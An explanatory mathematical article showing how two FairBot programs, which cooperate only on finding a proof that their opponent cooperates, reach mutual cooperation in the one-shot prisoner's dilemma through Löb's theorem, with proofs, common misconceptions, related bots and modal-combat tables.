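# How two FairBots cooperate: Löb's theorem in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

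## The game, the program and the logic behind it

FairBot is a computer program for playing the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Each player gains by defecting against the other, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In FairBot's version of the game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, explains why they cooperate despite this circularity.

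### The game

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The game is "one-shot" because they play it only once. The payoffs below come from Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
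|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns one point more either way, so in game theory terms it dominates cooperation. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both cooperated. They end up worse off because each player's switch from cooperation to defection gains that player one point but takes two from the other.

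The particular numbers don't matter much. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) state the game in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for any payoffs in which exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and mutual defection beats being exploited. But the payoffs must include everything that matters to the players, such as any reputation or sleep a player loses by defecting.

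In Vladimir Slepnev's draft *Loebian cooperation version 2*, the players choose programs instead of moves. Player 1 writes a program A and player 2 writes a program B, each of which takes the source code of another program as input and returns C or D. A runs on B's code and returns a move, written A(B), while B runs on A's code and returns B(A). The table above gives the players' points for these two moves.

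The argument for defection compared D with C while holding the other player's move fixed. A player can't do that here, because the opposing program may return different moves for different texts. CooperateBot, which always returns C, and DefectBot, which always returns D, ignore their input, so defection is still the better move against either of them. Against a program that uses its input, a player can gain by choosing the right text to submit.

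### Copying and simulating

One answer is a program that compares the opponent's source code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988; Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two copies of it earn 2 each, and it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Howard wrote his program in BASIC while McAfee gave a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Cooperating with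 any program on a list of approved source codes helps a little, but only among programmers who thought of one another beforehand.

The other obvious idea is for the program to run the opponent's code on the program's own source and return whatever move comes out. That gives C against CooperateBot and D against DefectBot, and the exact wording of the opponent's code no longer matters. Against a copy of itself, however, the program never returns a move, because each copy must simulate the other before it can answer, and the simulations nest forever. This can be fixed by having the program skip the simulation with some small probability and simply act, so that the nesting eventually stops. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that supporters of this approach think it more robust than the use of proofs. But it needs randomness and leads to a different family of programs.

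### FairBot

A proof can settle what a program does without running it. Nobody has to add up every pair of even numbers to know that the sum is always even, and a short argument about a program's text can likewise establish its output where a step-by-step run would take centuries. FairBot uses this:

```
FairBot(X):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
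```

X is the opponent's source code, and Peano Arithmetic is a formal system described below. As written, the program searches through infinitely many candidate proofs, so if none is right, the search never ends and the last line never runs. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic that is true or false of each opponent. LaVictoire and colleagues instead give FairBot an oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether a proof exists. FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of up to k characters, is ordinary code that always halts.

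The definition also mentions FairBot itself, which a program can do without circularity by using the same technique as a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine stores a piece of text T that contains the whole program except for a gap where T belongs. Filling the gap with a quoted copy of T exactly reproduces the program's source code. FairBot can construct its own source code this way and put it into the sentence it tries to prove. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computable functions, guarantees that such programs exist.

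The result about two FairBots goes back to Slepnev, who posed two puzzles in a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI cooperation in practice*. In the easy one, a program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it will return 1. In the harder one, two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that they will both return the same value. FairBot instead looks for a proof about the opponent's move alone. Slepnev offered proofs but warned that he had studied the subject for only four days. A later unpublished draft, which LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012, contained the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. In April 2013, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea further at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the theory of AI safety.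 Their 2014 paper reproduces Slepnev's proof with his permission. Other papers call FairBot DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

### Two answers that both seem to fit

When X is FairBot, both sides must return the same result, since the same program reads the same input. If both cooperate, each has a correct proof that the other cooperates, which fits the definition. If both defect, no such proof exists and each program reaches its last line, which also fits. The definition alone doesn't seem to determine which outcome occurs, and Barasz and colleagues grant that either looks philosophically consistent.

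People asked to predict what two FairBots will do tend to answer, wrongly, that both will defect. Critch asked this about FairBot_k with a very large limit, such as 10^100 characters. He reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question without hints, himself included, answered wrongly at first. The mistaken argument is that neither program can cooperate until it finds a proof, so both searches run to the limit and both programs return D. Some readers of Slepnev's post reasoned the same way about his easy puzzle. One wrote that to return 1, the program has to determine whether it will return 1, which requires determining whether it will return 1, and so on until the steps run out.

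Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of the same thought in terms of proofs. On this view, a proof that FairBot cooperates would have to show that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on forever, which no finite proof can do. The argument wrongly assumes that a proof about FairBot must retrace FairBot's search step by step. How a proof can avoid this depends on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

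### Proofs as numbers

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a computer can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given sentence. This matters for FairBot because, although finding a proof is harder, a program can search for one by checking all texts in order of length.

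Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition, multiplication and the step from a number x to the next one, x′. It also has induction: if 0 has a property, and the property passes from every number to the next, then all numbers have it. As an example of a proof in PA, take 1 + 1 = 2. In PA, 1 and 2 are written 0′ and 0′′. One axiom gives x + y′ = (x + y)′, so 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. Another gives x + 0 = x, so 0′ + 0 = 0′. Together they yield 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

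PA's language has expressions only for numbers, so PA can prove things about a program only if statements about the program are translated into statements about numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to do this by coding text as numbers. Each symbol gets a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The sentence 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1, and using these as exponents of successive primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can also be coded as a number, as can a program and the complete record of its run. "X(FairBot) = C" becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a run of X on FairBot's source that ends in C.

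Since checking a proof is mechanical, arithmetic can express the check too, as a relation between the number of a proof and the number of the sentence it proves. Logicians write □P for the sentence "some number codes a proof of P in PA". Levine distinguishes this from "PA proves P", which is a statement about PA in ordinary language. □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so it can occur as a line in PA's own proofs. It is true exactly when PA proves P, but whether PA also proves □P is a separate question.

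Three negative claims are also easy to confuse, as Duclaux and colleagues warn: that PA has no proof of P, that PA proves "not P", and that PA proves "P has no proof", written ¬□P. For example, let P be "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves "not P" in a few lines, directly from DefectBot's code. If PA is consistent, it therefore has no proof of P, yet it does not prove ¬□P.

### What Peano Arithmetic proves about its own proofs

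The explanation begins with three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. Löb arrived at them by simplifying an earlier set by Hilbert and Bernays. The arrow → means "if … then".

- **D1.** If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. A proof of P is a definite text with a definite code number, and PA can carry out the check on that number.
- **D2.** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Take a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P, put one after the other, and add Q as the last line. The result is a proof of Q.
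- **D3.** PA proves □P → □□P. This is D1 turned into a theorem of PA itself: if P has a proof, then it also has a proof that P has a proof. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the full argument at about a dozen tedious pages.

The principle □P → P, "if P has a proof then P", is not on the list. Anyone who trusts PA believes every instance of it, but by Löb's theorem PA proves only the instances for which it also proves P.

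The argument also needs the diagonal lemma, which carries the quine trick over from programs to sentences. For any property A that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if A holds of D's code number". To build D, let β(x) be the formula "A holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". Putting β's own code number into β gives D. D then states that A holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting β's code number into β, and that sentence is D itself. D is often described as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma provides only a provable equivalence between two sentences, not sameness of meaning. FairBot needs only the equivalence, and Barasz and colleagues use the lemma to write FairBot, with its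 reference to itself, as a formula of arithmetic.

These tools give a short proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if ¬□G". In particular, PA proves G → (□G → ⊥). By D1, PA also proves □(G → (□G → ⊥)), and applying D2 twice gives □G → (□□G → □⊥). D3 gives □G → □□G, so PA proves □G → □⊥ or, equivalently, ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. By D1 it would then prove □G, which contradicts ¬□G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

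Anything follows from a contradiction, so PA proves □⊥ → □P for every sentence P. If PA proved that some sentence has no proof, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. PA can confirm that a proof exists by checking it, but it cannot prove that a sentence has no proof, even when the sentence is "DefectBot cooperates".

PA can't prove its own consistency, so PA+1 adds it to PA as an extra axiom, ¬□⊥. PA+1 can then prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which is true but not provable in PA. The argument is that PA proves DefectBot defects, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. The new axiom rules this out. PA+1 doesn't prove its own consistency either. Adding that as another axiom gives PA+2, and the series continues without end.

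Consistency is weaker than soundness. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. For example, we can add to PA the axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. If PA is in fact consistent, so is the enlarged system. Otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the enlarged system is unsound, because its theorem □⊥ is false. Soundness matters for FairBot because it cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it can rely on that proof only if what the system proves about programs is true.

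We can now write FairBot's definition as FairBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(FairBot) = C]. If X is FairBot itself and H stands for the sentence "FairBot(FairBot) = C", the definition becomes "H if and only if □H". So two FairBots cooperate exactly when H, a sentence equivalent to its own provability, has a proof. The logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether sentences of this kind are provable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, long before anyone connected the question with a game.

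Put this way, the two outcomes no longer look symmetric. Mutual cooperation corresponds to the existence of a proof, which PA can confirm, while mutual defection corresponds to the absence of one, which PA can never confirm. Barasz and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to FairBot's "positive criterion for action", meaning that it cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. This criterion alone does not produce a proof of H. The proof comes from Löb's theorem, which answered Henkin's question three years after he asked it.

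## Proving that two FairBots cooperate

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P ("if P has a proof in PA, then P"), then PA proves P. P can be any sentence of arithmetic, and the theorem also holds for stronger systems that contain PA.

PA can't prove □P → P as easily as we can believe it. Löb's theorem looks wrong at first because □P → P seems obvious, whereas P itself may be very hard to prove. Three ordinary statements show why □P → P is harder to prove than it seems.

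The first example is 2 + 2 = 4, which PA proves in a few lines. An "if … then" sentence follows from its own conclusion, so PA also proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 4". Löb's theorem then implies that PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, which we already knew.

PA disproves 2 + 2 = 5, so "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5" amounts to "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof". The post *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* applies the theorem to this example. If PA proved that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof, it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it never proves the implication, even though the implication is true. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* draws the same conclusion for every false sentence.

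The third statement, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, concerns patterns that must appear when someone colours sets of whole numbers. It is true, but Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 that PA cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA can't prove "if the Ramsey statement has a proof in PA, then it is true" either. That claim is much weaker, and we know it is true, but PA could prove it only if it could prove the Ramsey statement itself.

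So PA proves □P → P for exactly those sentences P that it proves. Logicians usually see this as a limitation. The post *Comparing Payor & Löb* calls it "trust" when □P → P is provable and "belief" when P is provable, and gives the usual reading as "you can only have trust when you already have belief". The FairBot result uses the theorem in the opposite direction. If we can prove □P → P without first proving P, then P follows. We can't do this for sums, because a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 would not change what 2 + 2 is. But a program can act on a proof, so it can do something because there is a proof that it will.

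### A FairBot facing an exact copy

As before, let H be the sentence "FairBot(FairBot) = C". The proof has two lines:

1. PA proves □H → H, from FairBot's code.
2. PA proves H, by Löb's theorem.

For line 1, suppose that H has a proof. H is the sentence FairBot tries to prove when its opponent is FairBot, so the search succeeds. The program then takes the first branch of its "if" statement and returns C, as H states. We can carry out this reasoning in PA because it only involves reading a short program. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, stress that the supposition is hypothetical. Line 1 describes what FairBot would do if there were a proof, which we can establish without knowing whether there is one.

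Line 2 then supplies the proof. FairBot checks only whether a proof of H exists, and one does, so both copies return C. Lin and colleagues assume that PA is sound to get from "PA proves H" to this result, but the argument doesn't need such a strong assumption, because both copies would cooperate even if some other statement PA proves were false. The proof also rules out the outcome in which both searches fail, which had seemed to fit FairBot's definition too.

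FairBot cooperates if and only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and line 1 uses only the "if". The "only if" protects FairBot against opponents that defect, but it isn't needed to prove that two FairBots cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the two players here are the same program. This lets the single sentence H describe both moves. But CliqueBot also cooperates with an exact copy of itself, so this case doesn't yet show what FairBot can do that CliqueBot can't.

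### Two separately written FairBots

Suppose two programmers independently write FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, perhaps in different languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁(FairBot₂) = C" and B the sentence "FairBot₂(FairBot₁) = C". Then A ∧ B ("A and B") means that both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues present the following proof as the real version of the argument.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
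| 1 | □A → B | FairBot₂'s code |
| 2 | □B → A | FairBot₁'s code |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → □A, and □(A ∧ B) → □B | D1 and D2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem |

Line 1 describes FairBot₂, which looks for a proof of A, the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with it. If there is one, FairBot₂ cooperates, so B is true. Line 2 describes FairBot₁ in the same way.

Löb's theorem doesn't yet apply to either line, because it needs the same sentence inside the box and after the arrow. Line 1, for example, has A inside and B after. Joining A and B into one sentence solves this, but we then have to know that a proof of "both cooperate" provides a proof about each player separately, which is what line 3 states. Barasz and colleagues label line 3 a tautology, though it uses two of the derivability conditions. "If A and B, then A" is a truth of logic, so PA proves it,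 and by D1 PA also proves □((A ∧ B) → A). D2 turns this into □(A ∧ B) → □A. Anyone who has a proof that both cooperate can therefore add one line to get a proof that FairBot₁ does. The same argument works for B.

For line 4, suppose that "both cooperate" has a proof. By line 3, A and B then each have a proof, so FairBot₂ cooperates by line 1 and FairBot₁ cooperates by line 2. Duclaux and colleagues call such a hypothesis "self-fulfilling", meaning that a proof of it would make it true.

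Löb's theorem gives line 5. Since PA proves A ∧ B, it proves both A and B. FairBot₂ finds the proof of A, FairBot₁ finds the proof of B, and both return C.

Joining the two sentences is convenient, but we could instead apply Löb's theorem to A alone. Applying D1 and D2 to line 1, □A → B, gives □□A → □B. Line 2 is □B → A, so PA proves □□A → A. D3 gives □A → □□A, so PA also proves □A → A, and Löb's theorem gives A. D1 then gives □A, and line 1 gives B.

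Only lines 1 and 2 depend on the details of the two programs. The proof doesn't require their source code to match, so they can differ in comments, variable names and programming language as long as PA can prove those two lines. Slepnev wanted a solution with this property for his harder puzzle. People already knew how to make programs cooperate when they recognise each other as copies, but *AI cooperation in practice* poses the problem for programs as different as a human-made AI and an extraterrestrial "crystalloid" one.

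The two FairBots can even use different formal systems. Suppose FairBot₁ searches for proofs in S₁ and FairBot₂ in S₂, and PA can verify that both systems prove everything PA proves. A PA proof of A ∧ B then provides a proof of B in S₁ and a proof of A in S₂, which are the proofs the two programs look for. So PA still proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), where □ still means provability in PA, and the last line follows as before. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the opposite axiom, □⊥. The two systems contradict each other, but the programs still cooperate because both systems include PA, which proves A ∧ B.

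### Proving Löb's theorem

So far we have relied on Löb's theorem for the hard part of the argument without explaining why the theorem holds. Its proof works for any sentence P but is easier to follow when P is A ∧ B, "both FairBots cooperate".

The proof needs one auxiliary sentence, ψ. Consider the property that a sentence has when "if this sentence has a proof, then P" holds of it. Arithmetic can express this property, so the diagonal lemma provides a sentence ψ for which PA proves

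ψ ↔ (□ψ → P),

where ↔ means "if and only if". For the two players, ψ amounts to "if ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, paraphrase it as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". It appears in neither program's code, and neither program looks for a proof of it. It is a tool for building the proof that they do look for.

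| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | D1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | D2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | D2 again, from line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | the two FairBots' code, as shown above |
| 8 | □ψ → P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | diagonal lemma, from line 8 |
| 10 | □ψ | D1, from line 9 |
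| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 show that a proof of ψ would provide a proof of mutual cooperation, P. Someone with a proof of ψ can derive "if ψ has a proof, then P" from ψ. D3 guarantees that they can also prove that ψ has a proof, by checking the one they have. Together, these give a proof of P. These steps work for any P, even a false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5.

The proof first uses the FairBots' behavior in line 7. If there is a proof that they cooperate, they cooperate. Lines 6 and 7 together imply that if ψ has a proof, both FairBots cooperate (line 8).

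In line 8, PA proves □ψ → P. The diagonal lemma made ψ equivalent to this sentence, so PA also proves ψ. By D1, PA then proves □ψ, the statement that ψ has a proof. This is the condition in line 8, so PA proves P, and both FairBots cooperate.

The previous section's proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem began with the same steps. If P is the contradiction ⊥, then □ψ → P is ¬□ψ, and ψ becomes Gödel's sentence G. Lines 1 to 6 then give □G → □⊥. The argument can't continue to line 7, because that line would be □⊥ → ⊥, which states that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove this if it is consistent.

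Löb's proof may still look like a trick that could prove anything, because it resembles Curry's paradox. That paradox begins with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then 2 + 2 = 5". Suppose the sentence is true. Then if it is true, 2 + 2 = 5. We supposed that it is true, so 2 + 2 = 5. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, then 2 + 2 = 5, which is the sentence itself. So it is true, and 2 + 2 = 5. Löb's proof has the same shape but uses "has a proof" in place of "is true", which blocks the paradox. If we suppose that ψ has a proof, we reach only □P, "P has a proof", and getting from □P to P takes a separate premise. The FairBots' code supplies that premise, but nothing supplies it for 2 + 2 = 5.

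Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, without using ψ. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and consider the system formed by adding the axiom ¬P, which says that the FairBots don't both cooperate. From ¬P and □P → P, this enlarged system proves ¬□P, which says that PA has no proof of P. The enlarged system can also prove that if PA has no proof of P, then adding ¬P to PA doesn't lead to a contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So PA and ¬P together lead to a contradiction, which means that PA proves P.

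Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to verify that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. This result needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem, because the proof that FairBot_k searches for must fit within k characters. They also point to a 2026 Lean library by A. M. Berns that covers the programs of Barasz and colleagues, which search for proofs with no limit on length.

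### The mistake in "neither will make the first move"

People often phrase the objection from the previous section by saying that each FairBot waits for the other, so one of them would have to cooperate first, without proof that the other will.

Critch and colleagues put the question about FairBot_k to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, with about five minutes for discussion in small groups. Around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Critch and colleagues trace nearly all of these answers to one of three ways of thinking. Some people try to work up from smaller values of k, as they might work through the rounds of a repeated game. This fails because there is only one round, and FairBot_k's move depends on proofs about FairBot_k, not about versions with a smaller limit. Others conclude that the question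 has no definite answer, so no short proof can settle it and the program must defect by default. The most common approach is the endless regress of proofs about proofs described in the previous section.

Neither FairBot has to move first, because FairBot₁ receives FairBot₂'s source code rather than its move, and the code is available from the start. We could run FairBot₁ on Monday and FairBot₂ on Friday and get the same result. On Monday, FairBot₁ searches through candidate proofs until it finds a proof of B like the one given above. That proof is correct even though FairBot₂ has not yet run, because it is about what FairBot₂'s code returns.

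Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem does not depend on the order in which the program examines candidate proofs. If a programmer put the proof of mutual cooperation first, both programs would accept it and cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second. Changing the order could not help if each program were really waiting for the other.

The objection rests on a correct premise, that FairBot₁ cooperates only if there is a proof that FairBot₂ does and vice versa, and a false assumption, that a proof about a search must repeat the steps of the search. The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't step through either program's list of candidate proofs. The only fact it uses about each search is what the program returns if the proof it is looking for exists, which is easy to see from the code.

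Line 10, □ψ, states that a proof of ψ exists. Lines 1 to 9 are such a proof, so PA can prove □ψ by checking their code number. The full proof therefore contains a quotation of one of its earlier parts and a check that this part is correct. The regress doesn't return, because the proof doesn't contain a quotation of the whole of itself, and its length is finite.

Neither FairBot takes a leap of faith, because FairBot never cooperates without a proof. The argument does suppose things it hasn't established, such as "suppose that ψ has a proof", but only to derive "if ψ has a proof, then P". Mathematicians routinely make such suppositions without committing themselves to them. By the time PA proves □ψ outright, it has already proved ψ.

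Some dissatisfaction may remain, and Critch and colleagues share it. They find ψ abstract and hard to relate to the players. They conjectured that Löb's theorem has a more direct proof, which would refer to itself as a whole:

1. This proof is a proof of P.
2. Therefore □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P.
4. Therefore P.

This is closer to how one would want to explain the result, but one still has to show that a formal proof can refer to itself as it does in the first line. The standard proof does this with ψ and the diagonal lemma. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* avoids using Löb's theorem in the cooperation proof by starting from a different but equivalent definition of fairness, although proving the equivalence still requires the theorem.

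Critch and colleagues use their four-line template to imagine two institutions, each with a firm policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Representatives inspect each other's policies and sign a statement predicting that both institutions will cooperate. The statement gives each side grounds to conclude that the other will cooperate, so each cooperates under its existing policy. It is not a contract and adds no penalty for defecting. No theorem covers real institutions, whose policies are not formal code, but the example counters the idea that somebody has to go first, because both institutions act on the same statement.

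### Why "because it is better for them" is not a proof

A different argument, older than FairBot, reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two fully rational players in the same situation will reason the same way, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so both cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

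Whatever its merits for rational people, the argument from symmetry does not explain why two FairBots cooperate. Two exact copies of FairBot must make the same move, and 2 points each is better than 1, but FairBot does not compare the two outcomes. Its code contains no payoffs, as Duclaux and colleagues observe of all the programs they study. If we changed the table so that each player lost a thousand points when both cooperated, two FairBots would still cooperate, by the same proof. The payoffs matter only to the people who decide whether to submit FairBot.

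CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. Let E be the sentence "CupodBot(CupodBot) = D". If E has a proof, CupodBot finds it and defects, so PA proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E. Two CupodBots therefore defect against each other and earn 1 point each, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 2 each. Critch and colleagues prove this for CupodBots with a sufficiently large limit on proof length. They report that many readers expected the opposite, since CupodBot seems the nicer program. It gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, and it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. But Löb's theorem applies equally to cooperation and defection. The outcome depends on which one the program searches for a proof of, and CupodBot searches for a proof of defection.

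### Checking a proof of this kind

Arguments that use Löb's theorem are short, and it is easy to accept a bad one or overlook a good one. Four checks catch most mistakes.

1. Find the implication that comes from the code. It should have the form "if this sentence has a proof, the program makes this move", and reading the program should be enough to justify it. For the two FairBots, these are □A → B and □B → A. If the justification is that PA is reliable, or that the players would like the outcome, the argument fails here.
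2. Make sure that PA itself proves the implication. Being true is not enough, as "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5" shows.
3. Look for the steps that come from logic alone. Löb's theorem needs the same sentence inside the box and after the arrow, and the code often doesn't deliver that directly. In the FairBot proof, D1 and D2 bridge the gap by giving □(A ∧ B) → □A and □(A ∧ B) → □B.
4. Locate the self-reference. FairBot's code contains a description of FairBot, so that the program can look for a proof about its own match. The sentence ψ refers to itself within the proof of Löb's theorem. The diagonal lemma, or the quine technique for programs, justifies both. A phrase like "this very proof shows" anywhere else needs a justification of its own.

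A program called DIMCID shows how much these checks can matter. It defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues set its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, but Löb's theorem shows that DIMCID defects, even though CooperateBot never does. Let p be the sentence "DIMCID defects in this match". If p is true, DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" holds because its condition is false. By D1 and D2, a proof of p would therefore provide a proof of the sentence that DIMCID looks for, and DIMCID would defect. Hence PA proves □p → p, and Löb's theorem gives p. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code. Using the version of the theorem for limited proofs, Duclaux and colleagues showed that DIMCID defects against every opponent once its limit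 on proof length is large enough.

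## Computing a match, and seeing which changes destroy cooperation

So far each match has needed its own argument, and the wrong answer about DIMCID shows how easily such an argument can go wrong. For FairBot and many similar programs, we can instead fill in a small table that shows what both programs do and whether PA can prove it.

The method works for what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements PA, or a stronger system such as PA+1, proves about how the opponent plays against it and against certain simpler programs. FairBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents. CliqueBot isn't, because it compares texts and can treat two programs differently even when PA proves that they always make the same moves. The outcome of a match between two modal agents depends only on the formulas that describe them.

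### Filling in the table

Let A be the statement that player 1 cooperates and B the statement that player 2 cooperates. If player 1 is FairBot, its formula is A ↔ □B. The columns of the table are levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and every statement is either true or false at each level. Two rules determine which:

- □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level, and false otherwise.
- "And", "or", "not" and "if … then" work as usual within a level.

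Every □ statement is true at level 0 because there are no lower levels. This includes □⊥, which says that PA proves a contradiction.

PA proves a statement about the match exactly when the statement is true at every level of the finished table. The statement's actual truth value is the one it settles on as the levels go up.

For two FairBots, the formulas are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

| Two FairBots | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
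|---|---|---|---|---|
| □A | true | true | true | true |
| □B | true | true | true | true |
| A (same as □B) | true | true | true | true |
| B (same as □A) | true | true | true | true |

At level 0 both □ statements are true, so A and B are true. That makes □A and □B true at level 1, so A and B are true there as well. The same reasoning applies at each later level, so A and B are true at every level. Both programs therefore cooperate, and PA proves that they do.

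We don't have to fill in infinitely many columns, because a □ statement can change only once, from true to false. If □P is false at some level, then P was false at a lower one, and that lower level is also below every later level. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this fact to prove that every modal agent's move eventually stops changing. (Matches of this kind are often called *modal combat*.) We can stop when no □ statement changes between one level and the next, because nothing will change afterwards. A match with two □ statements therefore settles by level 2.

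### CooperateBot and DefectBot

Against CooperateBot, B is true at every level. So □B is true at every level, and A is too. FairBot cooperates, PA proves it, and each player earns 2.

DefectBot makes B false at every level, which gives a more interesting table.

| FairBot against DefectBot | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | false | false | false | false |
| □B | true | false | false | false |
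| A (same as □B) | true | false | false | false |

A settles on false, so FairBot defects and each player earns 1. But "FairBot defects" is false at level 0, so PA can't prove it. Arbital's *Modal combat* gets the same result by showing that FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to the formula □⊥, which is false, although PA can't disprove it.

"FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA also proves that ¬□⊥ is equivalent to Gödel's sentence G, the standard example of a true sentence that PA cannot prove, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot either.

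PA+1 can prove it because its extra axiom, ¬□⊥, is false at level 0 and true at every other level. The axiom therefore rules out level 0, the first column, and A is false in all the other columns. PA+2 rules out levels 0 and 1, PA+3 levels 0 to 2, and so on.

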